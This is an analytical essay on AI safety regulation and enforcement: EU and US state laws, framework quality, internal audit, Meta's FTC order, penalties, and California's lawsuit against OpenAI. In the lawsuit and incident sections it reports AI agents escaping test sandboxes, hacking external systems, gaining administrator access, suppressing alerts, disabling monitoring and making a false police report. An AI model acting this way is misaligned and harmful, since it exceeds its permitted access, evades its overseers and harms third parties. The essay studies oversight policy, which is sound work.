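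The European rules are the most demanding. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. It must also say who oversees risk, who is responsible for managing each risk, who monitors it, and who checks that the process works. The code is voluntary, but the EU can fine developers under its AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

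Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which California and New York do not. Without an audit, officials will mostly learn that a company has departed from its framework if the company tells them, an employee reports it or something goes wrong. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

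Companies have lobbied for a single standard. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that it was the first American AI company to announce it would sign the EU code, and asked the state not to duplicate or contradict such rules. Duplicate rules do create extra work, but a company that had to meet only one set would also avoid any stricter requirements in the others.

California's incident reporting rules are narrow. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the events that a developer must report to the state within 15 days include loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A rule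 based on injuries will exclude many near misses that a regulator could learn from.

### An early dispute over wording

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had already broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026).

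The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework, which called for extra protection against a model acting on its own. OpenAI said this applied only if the model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model had that ability. It also acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but a company that writes a rule, interprets it and then defends its interpretation is likely to find that it complied. When a contract is unclear, courts often choose the reading less favorable to the party that wrote it, and a safety law could treat unclear safety policies the same way. Developers, who may now benefit from ambiguity, would then have a reason to write clearly.

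### What the frameworks leave out

These laws can't achieve much if the frameworks are poor. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria included whether each risk has a named owner, whether the company has internal and external auditors, and whether a board committee oversees the work.

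Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had neither set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate nor said which capabilities would make them pause development.

The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, and they predate the many changes of 2026. A low score also doesn't prove that a company is careless, because it may do things it hasn't written down. But SB 53 enforces the written text, so a company could fully follow the best of these frameworks while doing about a third of what SaferAI thinks it should.

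Internal audit is probably one of the easier gaps to fill. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed that developers set up a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board. In companies, the people who run a project usually manage its risks, and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors are a third group, who examine whether the first two are doing what the directors think they are doing but do not decide whether to release a model.

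At OpenAI, such a team could have compared the tests the company monitored with the tests it ran, and told the board about the gap before July 2026. It could also have helped Boeing's directors, who relied on the chief executive for information about safety. Schuett also suggested that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that auditors slow things down, that managers can gain undue influence over them, and that their usefulness depends on their ability to recognise bad practices. The last limit is serious in AI, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them could earn more by building models.

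### The White House accord

The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for similar arrangements: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. This goes further than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its governance but not to have an auditor or a committee.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that never appoints an auditor breaks no law by ignoring it. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. If a company falsely tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its controls, a state can treat the statement as deceptive under ordinary consumer law. California has used the same kind of law against OpenAI.

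### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers must keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

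The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two legal claims but no separate claim under SB 53.

California's first claim against OpenAI is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to hold its models. According to the state, OpenAI left safeguards out of experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies.

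The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers conduct harming a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers people and institutions that rely on internet-connected computers, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing this way. This claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having promised anything. It addresses companies' tendency to neglect losses that fall on others. The state objects that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

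Ten Californian cities and counties sued makers of lead paint under nuisance law, and three of the makers settled for $305m in 2019. Lead paint stays on the walls until somebody removes it, but OpenAI can argue that it has already corrected the faults in its testing. If it does, the state will have to show a continuing danger.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

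IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents Bonta cites, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is easy to misread because Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA quotes his office as describing "at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that opens a forbidden web page during a test may be out of control without attacking anyone. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

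In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. Agents also allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this by deceiving the company, the incident might be reportable under SB 53 even though nobody was injured.

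The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If this is true, it would weaken SB 53, because the law depends heavily on employees to reveal what a company leaves out of its own reports.

### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

California wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models by setting up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up related profits, and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

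An injunction could matter more than the money, because managers would have to ask a judge to change or lift it, and ignoring it could put the company in contempt of court. OpenAI currently decides for itself whether to conduct its new reviews before training and internal use, but an injunction could require some of them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled it out for a problem its rivals share. According to The Vanguard USA, he also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations, and would keep working with the attorney general.

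Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. In November, four non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent bypassing a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that another non-profit sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. Private groups have a harder task than Bonta because this law requires them to show that they lost money or property. They also cannot collect civil penalties.

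But similar failures at other companies do little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. A stronger defence would rest on what OpenAI promised. In August, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every test and training run in which a model used tools. That admission helps California if OpenAI had assured people that it monitored all of them. If it had only called its monitoring "robust", it can argue that no reasonable person would have taken this to mean every run. No court has ruled on the allegations, and vague wording may protect a company under consumer law as well as under SB 53.

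California has a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366bn in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's dependence on this money makes Bonta's decision to sue more notable, but it is unclear whether California would press for an order that seriously slowed OpenAI down.

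### Meta's privacy order

A government order that sets out a company's duties in detail can still leave it room to do less over time. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking an earlier order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Facebook agreed to pay $5bn, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and accept a new 20-year order.

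Under the new order, Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it, and document the result. Independent directors had to form a privacy committee, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder, could not dismiss them on his own. He and designated compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and they could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor checked the privacy programme every two years.

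The order combined a gate, board oversight, personal liability and an independent assessor. Yet in May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found. The agency proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. Meta called the move a political stunt.

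Meta later planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy, according to internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a product update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements, then check for itself that it had met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. In October 2025, it cut staff from the organisation that did the reviews.

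Automation can make reviews more consistent and free experts to spend their time on difficult products instead of minor changes such as a new button colour. But it depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. If Meta made 10,000 changes a year, automated 90% of the reviews and wrongly classed 1% of those as low-risk, 90 risky changes would reach users without expert review. Meta could still truthfully report that it had reviewed every change. OpenAI now requires a safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and it will also be tempted to automate reviews as the number of jobs grows.

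### Penalties and revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn, or about $128,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, $1m, equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and New York's $3m equals about 23 minutes. At the same rate, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2bn, or 11 days' revenue. If keeping to its framework meant delaying a product that earned a tenth of its revenue by one week, Anthropic would lose about $130m in sales. California would have to prove about 130 violations, each at the maximum penalty, for breaking the framework to cost Anthropic as much.

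The $2,500 penalty in the OpenAI case is even smaller, but it applies to each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count deceptive statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. An AI company may therefore face much larger penalties under California's general consumer law than under the law written specifically for AI.

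### Do companies promise less?

A company that is penalized only for breaking its own promises can avoid penalties by promising less. SB 53 limits this by requiring developers to cover a list of topics, but they can still write about each topic in general terms or put their more ambitious promises in a different document.

Some companies appear to be separating their legal compliance documents from their voluntary safety policies. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which is based on definitions in Californian and European law, is separate from its Preparedness Framework. There is a legitimate reason for this, since a legal document needs stable definitions, while a research team may want to revise its tests every few months. But the split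 makes it less clear whether the state can enforce the promises that a company advertises most.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because Anthropic gave a different reason and a $1m penalty would hardly have influenced a decision about pausing its main business.

Larger fines would give companies a stronger incentive to promise less, so raising them without setting minimum standards may produce frameworks that are easier to obey and less useful. The EU partly avoids this by requiring frameworks to remain state of the art, although that phrase is vague and its meaning depends on what other companies do. A state could instead require every framework to include a few specific commitments, such as monitoring every run in which a model at or above a stated capability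 uses tools.

Enforcement may affect what companies disclose even more than what they promise. California built much of its case from OpenAI's own admissions, including more than 80 losses of control. Another developer's lawyers might advise it to count fewer incidents or describe them less clearly. Withholding information is also risky, since the suit accuses OpenAI of doing so, but a company can reduce both risks by not investigating incidents at all.

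A state could waive penalties for near misses that AI developers report promptly and in detail, while keeping its full penalties for serious harm and for incidents they hide. American aviation has a similar system. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.
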